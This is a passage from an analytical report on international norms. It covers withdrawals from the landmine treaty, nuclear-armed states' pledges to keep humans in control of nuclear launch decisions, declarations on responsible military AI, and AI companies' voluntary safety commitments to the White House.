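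Finland is the best test of the treaty because it had a lot to give up. After years of hesitation, it judged that it could defend itself without mines. It joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* (From dispensable to necessary), a report by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's decision to withdraw mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also lists political changes in Finland and the United States, as well as Finland's population and economy, among the causes.

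Finland plans to buy a million Finnish-made mines for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). That is roughly the number it destroyed. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula 2026) reports that campaigners have written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. The campaigners have little leverage, because both countries left the treaty lawfully and their allies have not punished them for it.

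Ukraine could not leave in the same way because a country that is at war when its six-month notice period ends must stay in the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty while the war lasted. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. UN News also mentions signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones.

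The rule on wartime withdrawal is meant to keep the treaty in force when armies are most tempted to break it. But it gives a government that fears invasion a good reason to leave while still at peace. Ukraine's difficulty may have given its neighbours more reason to do so.

### Was the norm ever internalised?

Some of the five governments had belonged to the treaty for more than twenty years, but all five were still willing to debate the ban, so they had not internalised it. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Unlike the governments accused of using gas, all five openly defended landmines as a legitimate weapon, and other governments can repeat their argument.

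These governments withdrew before using mines, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's test their public explanations are evidence that the norm still exists. The withdrawals have not started a wider exit. Membership fell from 166 in December 2025 to 162 in November 2026, as five states left and Lebanon joined. The damage is greater than that small change suggests, because most remaining members face no invasion that mines might help to stop and so give up little by staying.

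Norway is the only European NATO member bordering Russia that has stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the negotiations on the treaty's text and later led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would have meant abandoning a cause it was known for. This fits Petrova's emphasis on leadership. But Norway may also have less use for mines, because its border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

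## Human control over nuclear launch decisions: the AI pledge made by nuclear-armed states

Since 2022, most nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, or of decisions to use them, even as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). This promise requires much less of them than the earlier landmine treaty, which required armies to destroy weapons they owned. No government is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war on its own, so promising never to build one requires them to give up almost nothing. The promise could constrain them more if it also covered the software that detects attacks and helps to plan a response, and the governments' wordings differ most on this point.

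### In the loop and on the loop

Officials often describe the pledge as keeping a human "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains the term using a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected and authorised. A human is on the loop if the weapon can select and attack targets on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. A fully automated system has no human in either role.

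Requiring an officer's approval and giving the officer only a veto lead to opposite results when the officer does nothing. If a computer proposes a strike and the officer in charge does not answer, the strike goes ahead under the veto arrangement but not under the approval one.

The phrase "human in the loop" is harder to apply to nuclear forces than to a drone or an air-defence gun because a launch involves several steps. Satellites and radars watch for launches, software interprets their signals, officers judge whether an attack is real, planners prepare options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. A government that promises to keep a human in the loop still has to specify which of these steps it means.

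### What each government has said

In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that leading states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In June 2022 Britain made the earliest national statement on the Arms Control Association's list and encouraged the other nuclear powers to follow.

| Date | Government | Document | What people are to control |
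|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI strategy | Britain's nuclear weapons, "at all times" |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint paper for that year's NPT review conference | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | The same, for decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
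| November 2024 | United States, China | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | United States | Defence law for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| 2025 | Pakistan | Submission to the UN | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China | White paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems" |
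| February 2026 | India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States | Report to the NPT review conference | "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia | Report to the NPT review conference | "the field of nuclear weapons", where human judgement plays a decisive role |

The 2022 joint paper covers more than most of the other statements. It includes steps before the launch decision, such as telling a president that missiles are coming, and steps after it, such as sending the order to a submarine. Biden and Xi addressed only the decision itself. They also affirmed a need for human control, which is slightly weaker than each promising to maintain it over their own forces. Pakistan similarly supported the principle and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

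China's white paper seems to cover more weapons, but it doesn't specify who decides. It says that people must take "ultimate responsibility", which a leader could do after a machine had already started an attack. India's phrase might cover decisions about where to deploy weapons and how ready to keep them, or only decisions about using them.

The US Congress came closest to making the pledge binding when it put a version into law, but the clause is only a statement of policy and sets no penalty. Under the clause, AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. That principle does not protect the quality of the information behind those decisions.

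The American pledge has survived a change of president, even though Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, but its wording has changed slightly. In 2022 the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report omits the quoted words and promises a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions. One officer at the end of a largely automated warning process might satisfy the new version more easily than the old one. However, the drafters may just have been shortening the sentence, and the Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation.

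Russia's report mentions strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. That description does not fully fit Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate even if an attack had killed those leaders. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) recounts that Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to duty officers in a bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. If it works as Hoffman describes, a human would still make the final launch decision, but that person would be a duty officer rather than one of the leaders the report mentions.

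The list contains no similar statement from Israel or North Korea.

### When a person decides on a machine's advice

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would involve so few, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the warning. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but he helped determine what Soviet leaders were told.

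If software had taken Petrov's place and passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to fire. The wording Biden and Xi agreed on would permit software in that role. The 2022 joint paper would seem to forbid it, if judging a warning counts as an action critical to informing the decision. The three governments have not published a list of actions they consider critical.

Even when a person checks the warning, the check may be worth little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system runs for 100,000 days and a real attack comes on one of them. The system detects the attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, or about 100 times, so only one of its 101 alarms is real. An officer who compares each alarm with separate evidence might pass on five of the false ones to leaders, while an officer who has learned to trust the software might pass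 on 50. A human reviews every alarm in both cases, but the second officer sends leaders ten times as many false warnings.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, explain why officers might rely too much on such a system. A model's advice can appear more objective than a colleague's, and it arrives quickly, which leaves less time for deliberation or diplomacy. They also think the advice could be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. There is little data for training or testing, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in a real crisis. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the system misses particular threats.

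AI could also improve warnings, for example by combining signals from more sensors and giving officers more time to think. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. A military can hold this view and still automate a great deal, so the narrow pledge would require few changes to existing military plans.

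### Why China turned down a cheap promise

In terms of the earlier signing model, a government gives up almost nothing by keeping a promise about the final launch decision, and others have almost no chance of catching a breach. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but no government is likely to show its rivals the software in its command system, and it could change the software after an inspection. Insincere governments can therefore make the promise as easily as sincere ones.

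China declined to make the pledge when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* recounts that press reports had predicted a joint pledge, but the leaders did not set up formal talks on the subject. Instead, Biden's national security adviser was to keep discussing it with China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi.

Lawfare suggests that the pledge may have been unattractive to China partly because it required so little of the United States. The Americans had already made the promise on their own, so they were offering nothing new in exchange. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. The two governments had barely discussed military AI and did not trust each other. These explanations are plausible, but they are an American analyst's inferences about Chinese thinking.

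Other governments also hesitated over the pledge. The United States included it in a political declaration on military AI that it proposed in February 2023, but removed it from the version it published that November. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that many countries had welcomed the pledge but that it might have become a "stumbling block" to endorsing the rest of the declaration. Some governments evidently saw a disadvantage in endorsing it, perhaps because a pledge about command systems could invite questions about how those systems work. The pledge reappeared in a blueprint produced at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

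Xi accepted the narrower wording on 16 November 2024, when Biden had two months left in office. It is unclear what had changed. The wording required no inspections, which may have made it easier to accept.

### A demand from 118 states

States without nuclear weapons acted next. In October 2025 Mexico presented a draft resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The UN catalogue lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Mexico had begun consultations in July, and its delegate told the committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process.

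The UN General Assembly adopted the draft of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. Its first paragraph demands continued human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The second urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding, but its demand is broader than most of the national pledges because it covers whole systems and not only decisions or critical actions.

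The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, together with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The 118 supporters made up 61% of the UN's members, far more than the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But none of the supporters has nuclear weapons, so none had to change anything. All nine nuclear-armed states are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a single automated arsenal would defeat the norm's purpose.

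The pattern was similar a year later. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, specifically mentioning early-warning systems. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

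### The reasons for voting no

None of the governments that explained their opposition to resolution 80/23 argued for letting machines make launch decisions. Russia's delegate told the First Committee that separating nuclear questions from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should discuss such sensitive matters mainly among themselves. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) also records the complaint that the draft was premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

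The terms have no agreed meaning, as Russia said, but the resolution calls on states to develop common understandings, which could lead to one. Russia had also objected, in comments to the UN on military AI, to using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law does not define them. A few months after the vote, Russia promised in its own report that human judgement would have "a decisive role", but it did not define that phrase either.

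The United States, Britain and France said they could not support a text that left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, according to RSIS. The resolution mentions opportunities only for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent and harder to reverse. Australia, a close American ally, also wanted more about the benefits but still voted in favour. Its delegate pointed out that the text supported commitments the United States, China, Britain and France had already made. Britain's vote is especially hard to reconcile with its 2022 strategy, which encouraged other nuclear powers to make the promise the resolution urged.

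China gave reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers but abstained. Pakistan argued that the resolution covered too few of the risks, because AI could affect nuclear weapons in ways unrelated to command systems. It also said the text did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and what they disclose about them.

India abstained too. Within three months its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that his statement and the resolution share the same basic conviction. If so, India was willing to make the promise itself but not to vote for the Assembly's wording of it.

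Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Israel or North Korea among the governments that explained their votes.

### Is the pledge inert?

A sceptic would say that the pledge has had no effect and that the vote confirmed this. Governments that had promised human control were unwilling to support a non-binding text demanding it, and none appears to have announced changing or cancelling a system because of its promise.

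Mennesson and Harjani are more hopeful. They see the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear powers as a sign that the norm has some force. If resolutions had no effect, these governments could have let this one pass. Opposing it suggests that even non-binding texts can create expectations, and that the governments wanted to guard against those expectations.

This argument is weaker because the United States, Britain and France also requested votes that session on resolutions about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, the ban treaty and ways to reduce nuclear danger. They may have voted against the AI resolution more out of a habit of resisting nuclear resolutions written by other states than out of fear of this one. Voting no also has nearly as few consequences for a state as voting yes.

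Reaching Critical Will records separate votes on only two paragraphs, and neither was the demand for human control. The preamble's warning that AI can malfunction, hallucinate or show bias passed by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. The other paragraph only put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, but eight states voted against it and 44 abstained.

A government that thought the resolution was empty would have little reason to object to discussing it again. A yearly debate is a mild version of the review meetings that made the Helsinki pledges awkward for the Soviet Union, since it gives other governments a regular occasion to ask what has been done. The US objection to a wider resolution on military AI was also about where the process might lead. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation opposed that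 text as a step towards centralised control of the technology through global governance. A government could raise that objection and still agree with human control.

Nuclear-armed governments therefore seem comfortable with the promise as long as they choose the wording and nobody follows up. This is some evidence that they expect follow-up to be burdensome, but it does not show that the promise restrains them now.

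The agenda item for the 2026 session offers a better test than the first vote. If a nuclear-armed state moved from opposing to supporting an unchanged text, that would suggest that pressure was working. Its support would be much weaker evidence if sponsors had to dilute the text to get it, and a larger majority made up of states without nuclear weapons would be weaker evidence still.

### What would give the promise content

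In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that there were no agreed definitions, limits or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to carry out or enforce the principle of human control. The passage on human control had dropped out of the final draft at the NPT review conference two months earlier. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the limits of the UN effort to rivalry, uneven commitments and the division between states with and without nuclear weapons.

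A natural first step is to define the pledge's terms. RSIS asks what should count as human control and as oversight, and how anyone can hold a government accountable for systems it keeps secret. A useful definition would name the steps that need a person and say what that person must be able to do. An officer who approves a warning without seeing the underlying data has much less control than Petrov had.

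The United States tries to confirm a missile attack with two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars, so that a fault in one does not mislead its leaders. Governments could build on this practice by promising that a person will compare such independent sources and that no single AI system will interpret both. This would limit automation in the warning process, where it is most tempting, and would be much clearer than a promise of "human control".

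The promise would still be hard to verify. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed states only to inform other governments about their policies voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, so each state would choose what to reveal. It also calls for confidence-building measures, steps that reassure rivals without full inspection. States might explain to one another how their officers confirm a warning, or disclose serious failures.

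Even a voluntary description could make a breach a little more politically damaging, because a government's own officers and legislators can quote a detailed rule at home. That would matter more in Washington, London or Paris than in Moscow or Beijing, where officials face far less open criticism.

Governments may have good reasons to stay vague. A detailed description of the warning process might help an enemy deceive it, and a rule written today could prevent a state from adopting software that reduces false alarms. These concerns justify drafting the rule carefully and revising it as the technology changes, but they do not explain why the governments cannot discuss what their promises mean.

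### Trump, Xi and an agreement that nobody wrote down

China and the United States have since taken some steps towards regular talks. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If one country's software caused a false alarm or an unexplained military movement, such a channel might help officials find out what had happened before they reacted.

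The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports his remarks, but none of the written statements released afterwards included this agreement.

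If Bessent described it accurately, the understanding is much wider than the one between Biden and Xi, because it covers every military decision made with AI, not only the use of nuclear weapons. It may also require less human control, since a person who is merely "on the loop", watching an automated system and able to stop it, could count as involved in its decisions.

An unwritten agreement is also a poor basis for rhetorical entrapment. The Moscow Helsinki Group could quote a text that Soviet newspapers had printed in full. Anyone who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding would have to quote an American official, and Chinese diplomats could reply that their government had never said it. In the dialogue announced in September, the two governments could put the agreement in writing and settle whether a person must approve each decision or only supervise.

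## Declarations on responsible military AI: rising and falling endorsements

Human control over nuclear weapons is one of several promises governments have made about how armed forces should use AI. Between 2023 and 2026 they issued four non-binding declarations on what they call responsible military AI. The United States wrote one and endorsed two others, but did not join the fourth. It is a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because it is the strongest military power and much of the world's AI comes from American companies. The declarations are therefore a good case for studying what happens to a pledge that is easy to make when such a state leaves.

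### What the declarations asked for

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first of which met in The Hague in February 2023. The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) has 25 points, many of which only "recognise" a problem or "invite" someone to work on it. Its firmest promise is to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. It invites states to develop national frameworks for military AI, but it warns that adopting AI too slowly might put an army at a disadvantage. A government without a policy on military AI could sign the Call to Action without writing one.

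At the same summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued a revised version with ten measures that November. These include making military AI systems auditable, defining each system's purpose, testing it throughout its life and having senior officials review the most consequential uses. The declaration was more specific than the Call to Action, but it required little of the United States, whose Defense Department had adopted similar principles in 2020.

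The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. Its 20 points (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024) include the broad wording on human control over nuclear decisions that the United States, Britain and France had adopted in 2022. States also acknowledged that they can never transfer responsibility to machines. The Blueprint uses the word "commit" three times, each time about holding more discussions or helping countries with less expertise.

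Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026 and wanted "effective and tangible measures", according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The Pathways to Action from REAIM (2026) came closer to that than the earlier texts. It asks states to

- review the legality of AI-enabled weapons,
- train operators before they use a system in the field,
- keep audit trails and report incidents,
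- name a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer.

An outsider could check at least the last of these. But the text's requests are addressed to everyone "as applicable", and states are asked only to "consider" risk assessments and may withhold information for national security reasons.

The Pathways also left out the nuclear passage. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the text omits three of the five core recommendations from a global commission that the first summit had set up: a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

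### Counting the endorsements

| Declaration | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 32 on 1 November, 45 by the middle of the month, 54 by March 2024 | Yes, as its author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 40 three weeks later, 45 on a later list | No | No |

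The figure of 57 comes from the official list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), although news outlets at the time reported more than 60. The figure of 61 comes from *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). The Political Declaration is a separate process with many of the same members, so adding its counts to the REAIM figures would count those governments twice.

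At its peak, the REAIM series had endorsements from 61 of the UN's 193 members, slightly short of the suggested one-third tipping point. It initially did better among critical states. In 2023 every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia endorsed the Call to Action, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* notes. Of these four, only Britain and France remained by 2026.

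Support also fell as a share of the countries present. According to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), 96 countries took part in Seoul, so about 64% endorsed the Blueprint. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 (41%) did so on the day.

*A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) includes an undated list of 45 endorsing governments. The list lacks 24 of the 57 governments that had endorsed the Call to Action, including the United States, China, Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states, Serbia, Malaysia and Qatar. Twelve governments on the list had not endorsed the Call to Action: Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal and Ukraine. Of these, Pakistan and Ukraine had already joined in Seoul.

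A government's absence from a later list of endorsers means less than a withdrawal from the landmine treaty. Each summit produced a new text, so a government could drop out by not endorsing it. The 24 that dropped out never had to renounce what they had endorsed in 2023.

Of the 55 original supporters other than the United States and China, 33 also endorsed the Pathways. The American absence did not trigger the chain of departures that the threshold model allows for, and ten more governments signed after the summit even though neither the United States nor China had. Many governments were evidently willing to sign without the United States, perhaps because they believe in the principles or because signing required so little of them.

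### Why fewer governments signed in 2026

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports several explanations from delegates in A Coruña. Some said tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

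The first explanation seems to fit Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia. But two months earlier, the United States had voted against a UN resolution on military AI that all four had co-sponsored. They may have become more cautious after that vote, since RSIS notes that European governments spent the weeks before the summit worrying that the United States might annex Greenland. They may also have wanted fewer restrictions on new weapons, as they did on landmines. However, Finland also left the landmine treaty and still endorsed the Pathways.

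Afina's explanation is plausible for 2026 but does not fit the whole series. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action and attracted slightly more support. The Pathways became more specific just as the United States withdrew its backing, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each change affected support.

Brekelmans's dilemma applies to some of the measures in the Pathways. An army that delays a weapon until it has finished a legal review may fall behind one that does not. The dilemma is less of a problem for testing and training, because commanders want weapons that work and crews that understand them anyway.

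China's position is harder to explain. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says that China rejected the Blueprint mainly because of the nuclear passage. Two months later Xi accepted a narrower version in the statement with Biden, so China may have objected to the breadth of the wording. But China also did not endorse the Pathways, which had no nuclear passage. One possible reason is that China had recommended working through the UN since the first summit, as South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported.

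### The American reversal

In March 2024, the United States hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first full meeting on its Political Declaration. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the participants planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. Just Security reports that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. The declaration had 54 supporters, but none of them continued its meetings.

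The same reversal happened at the UN. After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a general resolution on AI in the military domain in the General Assembly, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report. The United States voted for it in 2024, as Klare recounts, but voted against its successor in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the final vote that December as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

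The 2025 resolution was hardly more demanding than the first. Its main new step was to arrange three days of informal talks. But the United States had a new government by then, and its diplomats argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, according to Just Security.

Rhetorical entrapment fared poorly here. Other governments could quote the United States' own declaration, yet the new administration seems to have faced few consequences for abandoning the work. Just Security notes that the administration's defence strategy dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. A government that takes this view will not be much embarrassed by reminders of its predecessor's promises.

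Petrova's work on landmines suggests that American opposition could even help, by leaving smaller states to lead. RSIS similarly argues that the middle powers that founded the summits could sustain them. The number of endorsements so far does not support this. The states that campaigned against landmines could also ban their own mines without American help, whereas governments that want to influence how companies build military AI need some cooperation from the United States, where many of those companies are based.

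### Did any armed force act differently?

There is little public evidence that any armed force has changed its conduct because of these declarations. The clearest evidence would be a government attributing a new weapons review, training course or procurement rule to one of the texts. UNIDIR (2026) describes its own report collecting existing national policies and good practices, but this does not establish whether the summits caused them.

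Several endorsements did not produce national policies because the policies came first. The United States adopted its principles in 2020, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, and Britain published its defence AI strategy in 2022. NATO members make up 24 of the 45 governments on the Spanish list. Most of the 45 also belong to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges them to review the legality of new weapons, so parts of the Pathways repeat duties they already have. The texts may matter more to countries that had no policy in 2023, but those countries generally have less military AI to restrain.

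The United States is the most informative case, because it had a large programme and a record of endorsement. A strategy that the renamed Department of War released in January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security, and limits AI to "any lawful use". It also calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". A strategy document is weak evidence of what soldiers and engineers do, and the department's older rules on testing may still apply. But the strategy shows that two endorsements and a declaration of its own did not stop the United States from changing its policy.

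The declarations have had more effect on diplomacy. They led to the global commission, regional consultations in which African governments took part, and the UN resolutions. They also became more detailed from one summit to the next, one of the early signs of hardening, but none added inspections or a shared definition of a breach.

### Stalled, or moving to the UN?

In January 2025, RSIS called the Blueprint a step up from the Call to Action (RSIS 2025). Thirteen months later, its assessment was much gloomier. The third summit had been held months late, fewer than half of the attendees had endorsed its text, and it had ended with no sign of a fourth. RSIS suggested that any future summit work on implementing the existing documents instead of producing new ones.

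The more hopeful view is that discussion is moving to the UN, where more states can take part. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in A Coruña that the summits were "at an inflection point" as UN processes grew. RSIS does not accept that the UN processes drew support away from the summits, since the same two governments sponsored both and meant them to complement each other.

The UN talks continued through 2026. The Assembly had scheduled the informal exchanges in Geneva for June. Early in November, the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reported that the UN had adopted the Dutch and Korean resolution for the third year in a row. UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security that summer, and in October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers.

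The resolutions drew far more supporters at the UN partly because they require so little. A government that voted for the 2025 text agreed to a three-day meeting, while one that endorsed the Pathways agreed, at least on paper, to audit trails and weapons reviews. Support can also be shallow, as the response to the first resolution shows. When the secretary-general asked for views on military AI, only 31 states replied, as Bruun and colleagues note, compared with the 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons.

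Autonomous weapons could also displace military AI in general as the subject of negotiations. Just Security expects that if states begin a formal General Assembly process on autonomous weapons, they are unlikely to agree to a second one on military AI in general. The separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The narrower focus would not necessarily be a loss, because narrow rules with real limits would probably be worth more than another broad declaration.

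On the available evidence, the summits have stopped gaining support, and the UN has taken over the discussion, so far without making the promises any firmer. The move has brought China back into a process it had stopped endorsing, but the United States now opposes that process. American opposition is not total, however. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports Geiss as saying that UNIDIR's new centre has received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia. Funding research and discussion commits neither country to any rule, and Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

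## AI companies' safety pledges to governments

Governments signed the declarations on military AI, but private companies build much of the technology. The largest of these companies made safety pledges, first to the White House in July 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set of pledges carried a penalty for breaking it, but by the end of 2025 the European Union, California and New York had turned some of the promises into law. Several companies have weakened or dropped other promises.

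### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists their eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

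| Promise | What the text left open |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers (red-teaming) | What result would stop a release |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | How much, since companies would only "work toward" it |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | How strong the protection must be |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Which flaws qualify |
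| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | How hard a watermark must be to remove |
| Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | Which dangerous abilities a company may keep quiet about |
| Do research on bias, privacy and other social risks | How much |
| Use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer | Almost everything |

The weights in the third promise are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

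Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier". Read literally, this meant that a company whose models always trailed slightly behind the leader's would never have to test any of them. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which closed that gap.

The text also set no deadlines, and AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that it did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so both sides presented the pledge as a stopgap. It required little change from the leading companies. OpenAI, for instance, had already brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

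### What the companies could show

The most thorough audit is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 companies. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

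Wang and colleagues report an average score of 53.3% in the preprint and 52% in the abstract of the published version. In the preprint, OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 44.6%.

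Companies did best on promises that already suited them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk the pledge named, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, but half the companies made no such content and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

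The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. (The preprint also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores add up to 8 of 48 points, or 17%.)

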